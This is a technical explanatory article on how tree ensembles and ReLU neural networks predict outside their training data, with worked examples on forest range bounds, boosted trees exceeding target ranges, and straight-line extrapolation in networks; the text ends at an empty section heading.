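# How tree ensembles and neural networks behave outside their training data

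## What does it mean to predict outside the training data?

Supervised learning builds a predictor from examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, with a target, such as the number of days that patient spent in hospital. A learning method searches for a function whose outputs are close to the known targets, and people then apply the function to inputs whose targets are unknown.

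The training loss is a model's average error on its training examples. Users care about the expected loss, which is the average error over all the data the same source could produce. Nobody can collect all of that data, so practitioners minimise the training loss and hope that the expected loss falls too. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes the standard procedure this way.

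The hope is reasonable as long as new inputs come from the same source. Statisticians describe that source by the training distribution, which gives the probabilities of inputs and targets. The distribution's support is the region of input space where it can produce examples. A point belongs to the support exactly when every open region around it, however small, has a probability above zero (Chen and Xia, 2026, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*). Predicting for an input outside the support is called extrapolation.

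Tree ensembles and neural networks, the two main families of model for tabular data, can fit the same examples equally well and still give very different answers outside their training data. Whether you can tell from a model's family if it will behave safely on unfamiliar inputs depends on what "unfamiliar" and "safely" mean, and each word can mean several things.

### The models

A decision tree divides the input space with a sequence of tests on single features, such as whether age exceeds 60. All inputs in the same final region, or leaf, get the same prediction, usually the average target of the training examples in that leaf.

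A random forest trains many such trees, each on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training data, and averages their predictions. Each split commonly considers only a random subset of the features, which makes the trees less alike (*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, 2025). Gradient boosting instead adds trees one at a time, fits each new tree to the remaining errors, and sums the trees' outputs to make a prediction. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are well-known gradient boosting programs. The benchmark *Beyond IID* (2026) tests all three, along with random forests and neural networks, on 142 datasets. "Tree ensemble" covers both forests and boosted trees.

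A neural network passes the input through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the training loss. In a ReLU network, the nonlinear function is max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum, so the network's output is piecewise linear in its input. Given enough units, a network with a single intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, but this guarantee does not extend to inputs outside the region.

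Tabular foundation models are a newer kind of neural network. Developers pretrain them on many tables (millions of synthetic ones for TabPFN). Given a new table, the model reads the training rows as context and predicts without changing its weights. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that pretraining draws the context rows and the rows to predict from the same process, so accuracy can fall without warning when the two come from different processes in use.

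### Three kinds of novelty

A table with one feature can show most of the problem. Suppose the input x runs from 1 to 10 and the target always equals 3x, so the targets run from 3 to 30. The training range is the interval between the smallest and largest values of x in the training data, so an input of 20 lies beyond it.

An input can fall inside the range of the training data but outside its support. If the training examples covered only 1 to 4 and 7 to 10, 5.5 would be such an input. In *Rethinking GA²Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built test sets of such inputs by cutting compact regions out of the interior of 40 regression datasets.

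The support is a practical place to draw the line because reweighting the training examples can correct for a shift inside it but not outside it. If deployment brings familiar inputs in new proportions, say mostly values near 10, an engineer can give each training example the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is the density of inputs in deployment and q their density in training. At x = 20, q is zero, so the weight would have to be infinite, and there is no training example to apply it to. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) draws the same line, stating that rigorous guarantees exist while the ratio stays bounded, but that outside the support a network's performance can be arbitrarily poor without further knowledge of the domain.

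An unseen combination is an input whose feature values each lie within their training ranges but never occurred together in training. Netanyahu and colleagues treat it as a special case of leaving the support of the training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A camel on grass would be an unseen combination, even though the collection may include many pictures of grass.

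Drug researchers face the same difficulty when they have tested drugs one at a time and want to predict the effect of a pair. Suppose a response measures 2 with no drug, 4 with drug A and 3 with drug B. If the effects add, the pair should give 5, and if they multiply, 6. The single-drug measurements fit both rules. In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) prove that single-drug data can determine the response to every combination within the tested doses if the response is the sum of separate effects for each drug and interaction terms, with random noise that acts inside the interaction terms and always pushes their sum in the same direction. Their neural network does not explicitly enforce all of these assumptions, so the theorem is not guaranteed to apply to it. Netanyahu and colleagues instead assume low-rank structure, of which the multiplying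 rule is the simplest case.

With many features, new combinations of values are hard to avoid. Šola and colleagues cite work reporting that most test points in high dimensions fall outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region that contains every example. Being outside the hull is a weaker condition than being outside the support of the training distribution, since a new draw from that distribution can fall outside the hull of a finite sample.

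In concept shift, the relationship between input and target changes, so a familiar input now has a different target. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of the usual name for a soft drink, which varies from one part of the United States to another. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) describes a model that learns to predict "complications" of flu and is then applied to patients whose doctors count more conditions as complications.

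No model given only unlabelled inputs can cope in general with a change in how the target depends on the inputs. Suppose the inputs in the small table are spread evenly between 1 and 10, and the target changes from 3x to 33 − 3x. The distribution of inputs stays the same, and the targets taken by themselves are still spread evenly between 3 and 30, but the correct answer at x = 1 changes from 3 to 30. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes this situation as especially difficult to notice, because detecting it requires labelled data.

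The predictions of both tree ensembles and neural networks depend on the old examples and the new inputs. If these are the same whether or not the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, the model will make the same predictions in both cases, and they cannot be right in both. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even complete knowledge of the old distribution and the distribution of the new inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data. This also requires assumptions that uniquely determine the new relationship.

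Such assumptions are sometimes fair. If only the mix of inputs or only the mix of classes has changed, reweighting recovers the accuracy. But Garg and colleagues construct an example in which both explanations fit the same observations and imply different error rates, so a method that assumes one gives the wrong error rate if the other is true. Collecting new labels is the dependable remedy. According to Dive into Deep Learning, relationships between inputs and labels mostly change slowly in practice, and a few more training steps on new examples can then update a network.

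Chen and Xia show that there is no definite answer to whether the relationship between input and target has also changed at x = 20. The training distribution determines that relationship only where it places some probability, so at x = 20 there is no old relationship to compare with the new one. The comparison is well defined only for inputs where the old and new distributions both place some probability.

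The kind of novelty a system will encounter depends on its task as well as its data. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two analysts who share one table of transactions. Alice looks for fraud among past transactions, so she can test fairly on a random sample held back from the table. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he has to test on transactions later than any in his training data. A random split would overstate the performance of models that exploit information leaking across time.

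### Why the training data cannot settle the answer

Xu and colleagues define the extrapolation error of a model f as the expected loss over inputs outside the support:

E[ℓ(f(x), g(x))], with x drawn from P.

Here g is the true function, ℓ is a loss such as the squared difference, and P is a distribution over inputs outside the support. The training data does not supply P, so someone has to choose which novel inputs count and how heavily. The result also depends on the values of g in a region where the training data has no examples.

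Suppose the small table records how far a spring stretches, 3 millimetres for each unit of weight, up to 30 millimetres at 10 units. At 20 units, the stretch is 60 millimetres if the line continues, but 30 if the spring hits a stop at 30 millimetres. Both cases match the table exactly at every weight from 1 to 10. A model that stays constant beyond the last example predicts 30, and a model that continues the line predicts 60. Each is right in one case and has a squared error of 900 in the other. A prediction of 45 is off by 15 in both cases, and any other prediction is off by more in one of them. Tree ensembles tend to behave like the constant model, and ReLU networks like the one that continues a line.

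More examples of the same kind would not help. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, consider any procedure that looks at n noisy examples and decides which of two processes produced them. In the less favourable of the two cases, its chance of being right is at most

Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where ε is the root-mean-square difference between the processes inside the training window, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the spring, ε is zero, and the bound is Φ(0), or one half, however large n grows. The result covers training loss, held-out loss and cross-validation, the usual tools for choosing between models. When ε is small but not zero, a large enough sample can in principle tell the processes apart.

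Their experiments show that a model can fit well inside the training range and still fail outside it. The sine function and a polynomial of degree 9 differ by less than 1.1 percent between −π and π but diverge outside that range. A network trained on the sine had an error of 0.3 percent inside the range and 155.9 percent between π and 3π. An identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x had an error of 0.3 percent in both ranges. Another pair of functions, x² and 4^(x−1), are equal at 1 and 2 and stay close in between, but at x = 10 their values are 100 and 262,144.

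Aguilar and colleagues distinguish their argument from the "no free lunch" theorems, which lose their force if real processes are smooth or simple. Those theorems need an unrestricted family of functions, whereas their own argument needs only two smooth candidates, so assuming smoothness does not rule out either one.

Measurements just past the boundary can tell the two worlds apart. At a weight of 11, the spring stretches to 33 millimetres in one world and 30 in the other. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, the chance of picking the right world is about 93 percent after one measurement and 99.9 percent after four, according to the formula that Aguilar and colleagues give for this case. These measurements distinguish only between these two worlds. A spring with a stop at 45 millimetres would give the same reading as a spring with no stop at a weight of 11, but a different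 reading at a weight of 20.

A learning method makes assumptions wherever the training data don't determine its predictions, and these assumptions are called its inductive bias. Predicting a constant value outside the data is as much an assumption about the world as continuing a linear trend.

### What "safe on novel inputs" could mean

People who call a model safe on novel inputs may have any of these properties in mind:

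- It is accurate, so that its prediction at x = 20 is close to the truth.
- Its error has a limit, even where the prediction is wrong.
- It signals doubt, by a wide interval, a low confidence or a refusal to answer.
- Someone has proved, before deployment, that its outputs stay within stated limits for a whole set of inputs.
- Where its outputs select actions, the system still pursues the objective its designers intended, and not something that merely coincided with that objective in training.

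A limit on a model's output limits its error only if the true value is also limited. In the spring example, a one-line proof shows that the constant model never outputs more than 30 millimetres. If the spring has no stop, the model's error is 270 millimetres at a weight of 100 and keeps growing with the weight. If there is a stop, the same model is accurate at every weight beyond 10, but we can't tell from its output whether that is more than a lucky guess.

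A model's uncertainty estimate can be appropriate even when its prediction is poor. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) proposes trees whose leaves each hold a Gaussian process, a model that returns an average and a spread. Far from the training data, the spread widens and the average moves towards a value fixed in advance, which may be very wrong.

The signal can also be misleading. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on a synthetic wave pattern. For 56.3 percent of the distant queries, the training data determined the answer for a model that had recovered the exact rule. Ensembles of neural networks were confidently wrong on those queries, and methods that measure distance from the training data rated the same queries as the most uncertain of all. One synthetic function cannot show how often this happens,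 but it does show that a query can be far from the training data and still be answerable. Rocha and colleagues also discuss networks that satisfy a true physical constraint, conservation of energy, but still predict the wrong trajectory.

Dive into Deep Learning offers an anecdote about an unnamed company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The engine drew every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector learned to recognize that texture. It scored very well on rendered test images, where finding the texture was enough to find the roadside, but it failed in a real car.

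## What do tree ensembles predict outside their training data?

If you move far enough from the training data in any direction, a tree ensemble's prediction stops changing. This happens with both random forests and boosted trees because of how each tree divides the input space. A random forest can only predict values between its smallest and largest training targets, but a boosted model can predict values outside that range, and sometimes does at unseen combinations of features.

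### How splitting leads to a constant

A program that grows a regression tree starts with all the training examples in one group. For each feature, it tries a threshold between every two neighbouring values, and it picks the split that leaves the targets closest to the averages of their new groups. It then splits each new group the same way until a stopping rule applies or there is nothing left to separate. The threshold is usually the midpoint between two neighbouring training values, as Numata and Tanaka (2020) describe in *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees*.

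In the small table where x runs from 1 to 10 and the target is 3x, the best first split is at 5.5. A tree that stops there predicts 9 for every input up to 5.5 and 24 for every larger one. A fully grown tree has thresholds at 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 9.5, so each example has its own leaf. The leaf containing the example at 10 covers every input above 9.5, so the tree predicts 30 at 11, at 20 and at a million.

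With several features, each leaf covers a box with sides parallel to the axes, because each test compares one feature with one threshold. The outermost boxes extend outward without limit. Along any straight line away from the data, each feature either stays fixed or eventually passes its last threshold. After that, no test result changes, so each tree's prediction is constant, and so is the average or sum of the trees' predictions.

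The boxes together cover the whole input space, so every input lands in exactly one leaf of each tree. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) incorrectly describes some inputs as falling "outside all leaf boundaries". In its test, one feature reached 15.3, against a training maximum of 7.5, and XGBoost's squared error on two of the targets was about 13 and 114 times that of always predicting the test average. The paper attributes these errors to extrapolation. The model gave these inputs the values of ordinary leaves, and those values were badly wrong for the day tested.

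Time is a common case, since every future date lies beyond the training range. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) notes that a tree model places later calendar years in the same leaf as the last training years. A model trained on data through 2025 would therefore make the same prediction for 2030 as for 2025 if the other features were unchanged.

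A feature that no split uses has no effect on the prediction, however extreme its value. Suppose someone had measured the spring only at 20 degrees. No threshold on temperature can separate the training examples, so the tree cannot split on temperature and predicts the same value at 600 degrees as at 20. A feature can also affect predictions in one branch but not in another. If a tree tests blood pressure only for patients over 60, a dangerous reading does not change the prediction for a patient of 40.

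New categories need a separate rule, because a category has no position relative to a threshold. The histogram-based boosting program described in *Ensembles*, part of the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, treats a category absent from training as a missing value. If the training data had no missing values for that feature, the program sends the input down the branch that held more training examples at each split on the feature.

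Gaps inside the training range produce jumps in a tree's predictions. If the examples cover only 1 to 4 and 7 to 10, a fully grown tree puts a threshold at the midpoint of the gap, 5.5. It predicts 12 at x = 5.4 and 21 at x = 5.6, where the true values are 16.2 and 16.8. Combining many trees may not smooth the jump much. Numata and Tanaka point out that in sparse regions the thresholds of different trees can fall at the same midpoint, so a forest's predictions look like steps. Their method randomises the thresholds and replaces the constant in each leaf with a linear fit.

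### Why a forest stays within the range of its targets

Since a tree predicts the average target in the leaf that the input reaches, we can write its prediction as a weighted sum over all n training examples:

ŷ(x) = w₁(x)y₁ + w₂(x)y₂ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ.

If the leaf contains k examples, each has weight 1/k and all other examples have weight zero. A forest averages the predictions of its trees, so an example's weight in the forest is the average of its weights in the trees. Bagging grows each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement, so an example drawn twice counts twice within its leaf. In every case the weights are non-negative and sum to one.

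These two properties limit the prediction. No target exceeds the largest one, y_max. Multiplying each inequality yᵢ ≤ y_max by a non-negative weight preserves it, and adding the results gives

ŷ(x) ≤ (w₁(x) + … + wₙ(x)) · y_max = y_max.

The same steps with the smallest target give the lower limit. The argument does not depend on where x lies, so the limits hold for every possible input. *Generalised Boosted Forests* (2021) likewise states that a forest's outputs are convex combinations of its training signals and stay within any bounds on those signals.

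When one forest predicts a list of numbers, averaging also preserves any linear equation or inequality that all the training targets satisfy. For example, suppose each target lists the heights of three water tanks, and the heights add up to 100 in every training example. The forest applies the same weights to all three heights, so its predicted heights also add up to 100.

O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, applied this to a climate model. They trained a forest to reproduce a conventional scheme for convection, the process by which warm, moist air rises and rain forms. The inputs were the temperature and humidity at each level of a column of air, along with the surface pressure, and the outputs were the rates at which convection changes temperature and humidity. In every training example, the column's energy was conserved and rainfall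 was never negative. Both conditions are linear in the outputs, so the forest satisfied them exactly. A small neural network they tried early on needed a correction after each prediction to conserve energy.

O'Gorman and Dwyer also expected the averaging to make the climate model more stable, because the forest's outputs could not be far from the training values even when its inputs were. But an output can satisfy the energy equation and still be wrong for the column of air being modeled.

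A forest's predictions may not satisfy a nonlinear condition even when every training target does. For example, if each target is a direction recorded as an arrow of length one, averaging an arrow pointing east with one pointing north gives an arrow of length about 0.71. Predictions can also violate linear equations if each output has its own forest, because each forest then averages the training targets with its own weights.

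### What bagging does at the edge

The fully grown tree predicted 30 at x = 20, but a bagged forest predicts about 28.5. For each tree in the forest, the program draws ten examples from the table with replacement. Each draw has a 9 in 10 chance of missing the example at x = 10, so the chance that the whole sample misses it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. When that happens, the tree's outermost leaf holds the drawn example with the largest x.

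| Largest input in the sample | Chance | That tree's prediction at x = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.1% | 30 |
| 9 | 24.1% | 27 |
| 8 | 7.9% | 24 |
| 7 | 2.2% | 21 |
| 6 or less | 0.6% | 18 or less |

The average of the predictions, weighted by their chances, is 28.5. The second column also gives the forest's weights on the training examples. At x = 20, about 65 percent of the weight is on the example at 10, 24 percent is on the example at 9, and the rest is on examples at lower x.

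The forest also predicts 28.5 at x = 10, where the true value is 30, even though the training data include that example. So a bagged forest starts to fall short before it leaves the training range. This part of the error shrinks with more data. With 100 examples spread evenly between 1 and 10, each tree would have about a 37 percent chance of missing the last one, but the next example would be so close that the forest would fall short at x = 10 by only about 0.16. More data from the same range would not bring the forest close to the true value at x = 20, which is 60 if the spring has no stop.

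*Generalised Boosted Forests* reports a related problem in its experiments. Its prediction intervals missed the true value too often where the signal was very large or very small, which was also near the edge of the data. The paper suggests that much of this may be an edge effect, because most of the examples that influence a prediction there lie towards the centre.

### Forests as smoothers that adapt to the input

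*Why do Random Forests Work?* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2024) studies how a forest's weights change as inputs become less like the training data. It treats forests as smoothers, the statistical term for methods that predict by averaging observed targets. A forest smooths more when it spreads its weight over many examples than when it puts all its weight on one.

Two training examples show why the amount of smoothing varies. Suppose (0,0) has target 0 and (1,1) has target 1. A split on either feature separates them perfectly, so a program that breaks ties at random will produce trees of both kinds. The trees agree on both training examples, but at the new input (1,0), a tree that splits on the first feature predicts 1 and a tree that splits on the second predicts 0. A forest with equal numbers of each predicts 0.5. Near the training examples, the forest in effect copies the nearest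 one, but at (1,0) it averages the two because the data did not determine where the boundary should lie.

Curth and colleagues measure this with an effective number of neighbours. For a single input, their measure comes to

1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

If k examples share the weight equally, the result is k. For the bagged forest at x = 20 it is about 2.

The main experiment used 500 training inputs with five features, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and targets computed from a known formula. The test inputs were the training inputs with every feature shifted by a random amount of up to δ in either direction. Each forest had 50 fully grown trees and no bagging, so that every tree fitted the training data perfectly. A single fully grown tree always uses one training example to make a prediction, but as δ increased, the forests spread their weight over more examples. The models were not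 retrained between tests, so this change came entirely from the trees matching the same input to a wider range of training examples.

The extra smoothing made the forests more accurate than single trees, even when the targets contained no noise. With no shift, both reproduced the targets exactly. The forests' advantage appeared at moderate shifts and shrank at very large ones, where neither method had much relevant training data. Restricting each split to a random subset of features improved the predictions up to a point, but too much randomness made them worse.

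Curth and colleagues varied the distance only on this simulated function. On four real datasets, they confirmed the simpler finding that averaging fully grown trees smooths predictions for new inputs and reduces their error.

Their account explains why a forest can do better than its trees on moderately unfamiliar inputs, but an input's weights stop changing once it has passed the last threshold of every feature. In the table with one feature, the weights at 11 and at 1,000 are the same. A forest without bagging does not smooth at all on that table, because its fully grown trees are all identical.

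### How boosting differs

With squared error as the loss, gradient boosting follows these steps:

1. Start with a constant prediction F₀, the average of the training targets.
2. For each training example, compute the residual rᵢ = yᵢ − Fₘ₋₁(xᵢ), which is the error that remains after the first m − 1 trees.
3. Fit a small tree hₘ to the residuals, so that each leaf predicts the average residual of its examples.
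4. Add a fraction η of the new tree to the model: Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + η·hₘ(x).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the model has the chosen number of trees.

The fraction η is the learning rate. For other losses, the trees fit the negative gradient of the loss instead of the residual.

Each tree in this sum is bounded in the same way as a tree in a forest. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) writes each boosted tree's output as a weighted average over the training examples, and notes that the weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one for any input, familiar or not. The tree averages residuals, so its output stays within the range of the residuals at that step. That bound does not limit the total, because a new input can land in a leaf with a large positive correction in one tree and in another such leaf in the next, even if no training example received both corrections.

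By tracing the residuals back to the original targets, *AXIL* (Geertsema and Lu, 2023) shows that a boosted model trained with squared error still predicts a weighted sum of the training targets, with weights that sum to one, if we hold the structure of the fitted trees fixed. Some weights can be negative, however, because each tree fits what is left after subtracting the earlier predictions. The proof of the forest's bound therefore fails for boosting, because it multiplies inequalities by the weights, and multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality.

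Negative weights might also make a forest's predictions violate a condition that the training data satisfy, such as non-negative rainfall. The predictions would still satisfy a linear equation that holds in the training data if all the outputs shared the same trees, because the equation then needs only weights that sum to one.

### Boosted trees at an unseen combination

The smallest case of a prediction beyond the training targets has three training examples and two features. The input (0,0) has target 0, and (1,0) and (0,1) both have target 1. The input (1,1) is then a combination of feature values that is not in the training data.

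Suppose each tree has one split and the learning rate is 1. The model starts at the average target, 2/3. The two features are equally good for the first split, so let the program choose the first feature. The residual at (1,0) is 1/3, and the average residual of the other two examples is −1/6. The first tree adds these values on either side of its split, and (1,1) receives the same correction as (1,0). The second tree splits on the second feature, where (1,1) receives the same correction as (0,1). The predictions develop like this:

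| Trees | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.875 | 1.75 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The prediction at (1,1) converges to 2, twice the largest training target. It has to, because each tree depends on only one feature and the whole model is therefore a function of the first feature plus a function of the second. For any such model,

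F(1,1) = F(1,0) + F(0,1) − F(0,0),

and a perfect fit to the training data makes this 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. In the terms of Geertsema and Lu, the weights at (1,1) are −1 for the example at (0,0) and 1 for each of the others. They sum to one, and the negative weight is what takes the prediction out of range.

With two levels of splits per tree, the boosted model's prediction at (1,1) instead converges to 1 without exceeding it. If a tree splits first on the first feature, the example at (1,0) is alone in its group, so the program does not split that group again, and (1,1) shares a leaf with (1,0). If the tree splits first on the second feature, (1,1) shares a leaf with (0,1). Either way, each new tree gives (1,1) the same correction as an example whose target is 1. A single fully grown tree also predicts 1. A bagged forest predicts about 0.96, because one bootstrap sample in 27 contains only copies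 of (0,0), and the tree grown on that sample predicts 0 everywhere.

Neither 1 nor 2 is correct in general. The two drugs from the previous section illustrate the assumption behind each answer. The response was 2 with neither drug, 4 with drug A alone and 3 with drug B alone.

| Model | Targets 0, 1, 1 | Drug responses 2, 4, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted one-split trees | 2 | 5 |
| Boosted two-level trees | 1 | 4 |
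| Single fully grown tree | 1 | 4 |

Boosted one-split trees predict 5 for the pair of drugs, which is right if the effects add. The deeper trees split on drug A first because it has the larger effect, and splitting the group with drug A further would not improve the fit. They therefore predict 4, as though drug B did nothing for anyone already taking drug A. If the effects multiply, the true response is 6, and the one-split trees are closer even though their prediction is out of range. If drug B adds nothing for people taking drug A, the deeper trees are right and the one-split trees overshoot.

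### The largest training target is not always a ceiling

The common claim that tree-based models cannot predict beyond the range of their training data is close to correct when there is only one feature. freerangestats.info's *Extrapolation is tough for trees!* (2016), for instance, plots a random forest and XGBoost on a dataset with one input and one target, and treats the limitation as common to both. An input beyond the last threshold gets exactly the same prediction as the outermost training example, so a boosted model can only exceed that example's target by fitting it badly.

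With two or more features, a new input may land in a corner of the feature space that contains no training examples. Boosted trees can predict values above the largest training target, unlike single trees and forests. Their predictions still become constant far from the data, and they have a maximum because a finite number of trees with finite leaf values can produce only finitely many sums. Adding up the largest correction in each tree gives a simple upper limit. Finding the true maximum takes more work because there may be no single input that reaches all those leaves.

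*Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* (2026) tested boosted trees that were trained on many individual time series and then used to forecast the total of those series, which could be far larger than any one of them. Across 48 fitted models, the highest forecast of the total was 0.95 times the largest training target. The paper therefore treats the largest training target as an upper limit that held for boosted trees in its tests but is guaranteed only for a single tree fitted directly to the targets.

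This result may not apply to other kinds of new inputs. A total and the largest individual series are probably both large on all the inputs that reflect size, so the trees had training examples in roughly the same corner of the input space as the total, whereas there were no training examples in the corner around the input (1,1).

A boosted model can also predict values below the smallest target. If we reverse the targets in the three-point example, so that (0,0) has target 1 and the other two have target 0, the prediction of boosted one-split trees at (1,1) converges to −1. A user on a forum run by the software company SAS reported that his boosted model predicted negative values, although the target was never negative in the training data and realistically never could be. Someone replied that boosting goes out of range where the model fits poorly, and that more trees with a lower learning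 rate sometimes help. That advice makes sense for inputs like the training examples, but in the three-point example more trees would push the prediction at (1,1) closer to −1.

### What tree depth and learning rate change

Features interact when the effect of one depends on the values of others. According to scikit-learn, a tree of depth h can capture interactions among up to h features. Trees with only one split capture none, which is why their sum was additive in the example. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) puts the typical depth of boosted trees at 2 to 10, considerably less than in a random forest. Most boosted models in use can therefore represent some interactions.

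Greater depth does not restore the forest's bound, however. Take three features that can each be 0 or 1, and suppose the training data contain every combination except (1,1,1). Let the target be 1 when exactly two features are 1, and 0 otherwise. A two-level tree can involve all three features, but each of its leaves depends on at most two. Any sum of such trees satisfies

F(1,1,1) = F(1,1,0) + F(1,0,1) + F(0,1,1) − F(1,0,0) − F(0,1,0) − F(0,0,1) + F(0,0,0).

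A perfect fit to the seven training examples makes the prediction at (1,1,1) equal to 3, three times the largest target. Fully grown trees would predict at most 1, because (1,1,1) would share a leaf with one of the training examples.

Engineers can also enforce additivity directly. scikit-learn offers interaction constraints, which limit the features that may appear together along a branch. If no two features may appear together, each tree depends on only one feature, however deep it is, and a model that fits the three-point example perfectly again predicts 2 at (1,1). This setting is sensible when engineers know that the effects add.

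The learning rate changes how quickly the prediction at (1,1) approaches its limit of 2, but it doesn't change the limit. With one-split trees and a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction is about 0.98 after 10 trees, 1.64 after 50 and 1.90 after 100. A model with few trees and a low learning rate stays close to the average target, so its predictions can fall within the range of the training targets simply because training stopped early.

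The same thing happens beyond the range of a single feature. In the spring table, boosting with fully grown trees and a learning rate of 0.1 predicts 25.3 at x = 20 after ten trees and 29.9 after fifty. The prediction starts at 16.5, the average target, and each tree removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 30, so it never passes 30 however many trees are added.

Practitioners often use a validation score to choose the number of trees. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* describes stopping when performance no longer improves on the latest part of the training data, then refitting on all of it with that number of trees. If the validation examples include no input like (1,1), the score doesn't directly measure the prediction there, and two settings with the same score can predict 1 and 2 for (1,1).

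## What do neural networks predict outside their training data?

A ReLU network that fits the spring table can predict 60 millimetres at a weight of 20, where a single tree predicts 30. Far enough from the data, the network's output follows a straight line instead of staying constant like the tree's. By contrast, the predictions of networks trained on images tend to drift towards a constant as new images become less like the training images. Experiments support both findings, but they tested different kinds of inputs outside the training data.

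### Why a ReLU network ends in a straight line

With one input and one hidden layer of m units, a ReLU network computes

f(x) = c + a₁·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + … + aₘ·max(0, wₘx + bₘ).

Each unit switches on or off at x = −b/w, which puts a kink in the graph of f. The graph is straight between kinks. To the right of the last kink, every unit with a positive w is on and every unit with a negative w is off, so f continues forever as a straight line whose slope is the sum of a·w over the units with positive w.

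Two units are enough to fit the spring table exactly, with c = 15:

| Unit | w | b | a | Kink at | Contribution at x = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −5 | 3 | 5 | 45 |
| 2 | −1 | 5 | −3 | 5 | 0 |

Beyond 5, only unit 1 is on, so the final slope is 3 × 1 = 3 and the prediction at 20 is 15 + 45 = 60.

Other weights fit the table equally well. Suppose we add a unit with w = 2, b = −24 and a = −1.5. Its kink is at 12, so it outputs zero on every training example and the fit stays perfect. Beyond 12, the slope falls to 3 − 3 = 0, and the prediction at 20 is 36. Training on this table cannot correct the extra unit, because small changes to its weights have no effect on the training loss. With this architecture, the output always becomes a straight line eventually, but the line's slope and starting point depend on the weights.

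The same reasoning works with many inputs along a ray, the path of points tv as t grows and the direction v stays fixed. Each unit switches at most once along the ray, and each direction has its own final slope. Deeper networks can have many more kinks, but still a finite number.

A straight line cannot stay close to a curved target over a long range. Suppose a network has learned x² on inputs from 1 to 10 and continues beyond 10 in a straight line with slope 20, the slope of the curve at 10. It predicts 300 at x = 20, where the true value is 400, and 1,900 at x = 100, where the true value is 10,000.

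More data from the same range improves the fit only inside that range. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with twelve hidden units on x², using 5, 10, 25 and 150 evenly spaced points. The error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of kinks the networks used rose only from 10 to 12, the most that twelve units can produce. The extra data improved the fit mainly by moving the kinks.

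### How soon the line begins

Xu and colleagues studied how quickly a trained network's predictions approach a straight line outside the training data. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer (which they call two-layer networks), trained with squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime. In this regime, the network is infinitely wide, its weights start at suitably scaled random values, and gradient descent changes them in infinitesimally small steps.

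The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly training on one input affects the prediction at another. To compute it for inputs x and x′, take the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its weights at each input, then take the inner product of the two gradients and average it over the random starting weights. In an infinitely wide network the kernel stays the same throughout training. We can then write down the trained network's prediction, averaged over random starts, without running the training:

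f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y.

Here y lists the training targets, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input, and K holds the kernel values between every pair of training inputs. The prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets, as a forest's is. But the weights can be negative and need not sum to one, and with ReLU units they can grow without limit as x moves away from the training data. The argument that a forest's predictions stay within the range of its training targets therefore does not apply.

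By the theorem, the slope of f along any ray approaches a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. A distance proportional to 1/ε is enough to bring the slope within ε of that constant. This happens because a unit's input at the point tv is t(w·v) + b. As t grows, the bias b matters less, and the sign of w·v alone determines whether the unit is on. The fraction of units that have yet to switch shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t.

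Xu and colleagues then measured how straight the predictions of ordinary finite-width networks are. They trained networks under more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and settings, with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer. For each network, they picked 5,000 random directions and recorded about 100 predictions along each one, from the edge of the training data out to ten times its range. They then fitted a straight line to each set of predictions. The R² of this fit is 1 when the predictions are perfectly straight. They report in the main text that R² was always above 0.99, but in the appendix they give the more careful figure of over 96 percent of results. For comparison, the curve x² would have an R² of about 0.95 over a similar stretch. Most of the networks' predictions therefore became nearly straight almost as soon as they left the training data.

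A high R² here shows that the predictions were close to a straight line, not that they were accurate. Networks trained on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots did not extrapolate any of them well. With suitable settings, they could extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which bends where an input crosses zero but is straight along every ray from the origin.

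### When the line has the right slope

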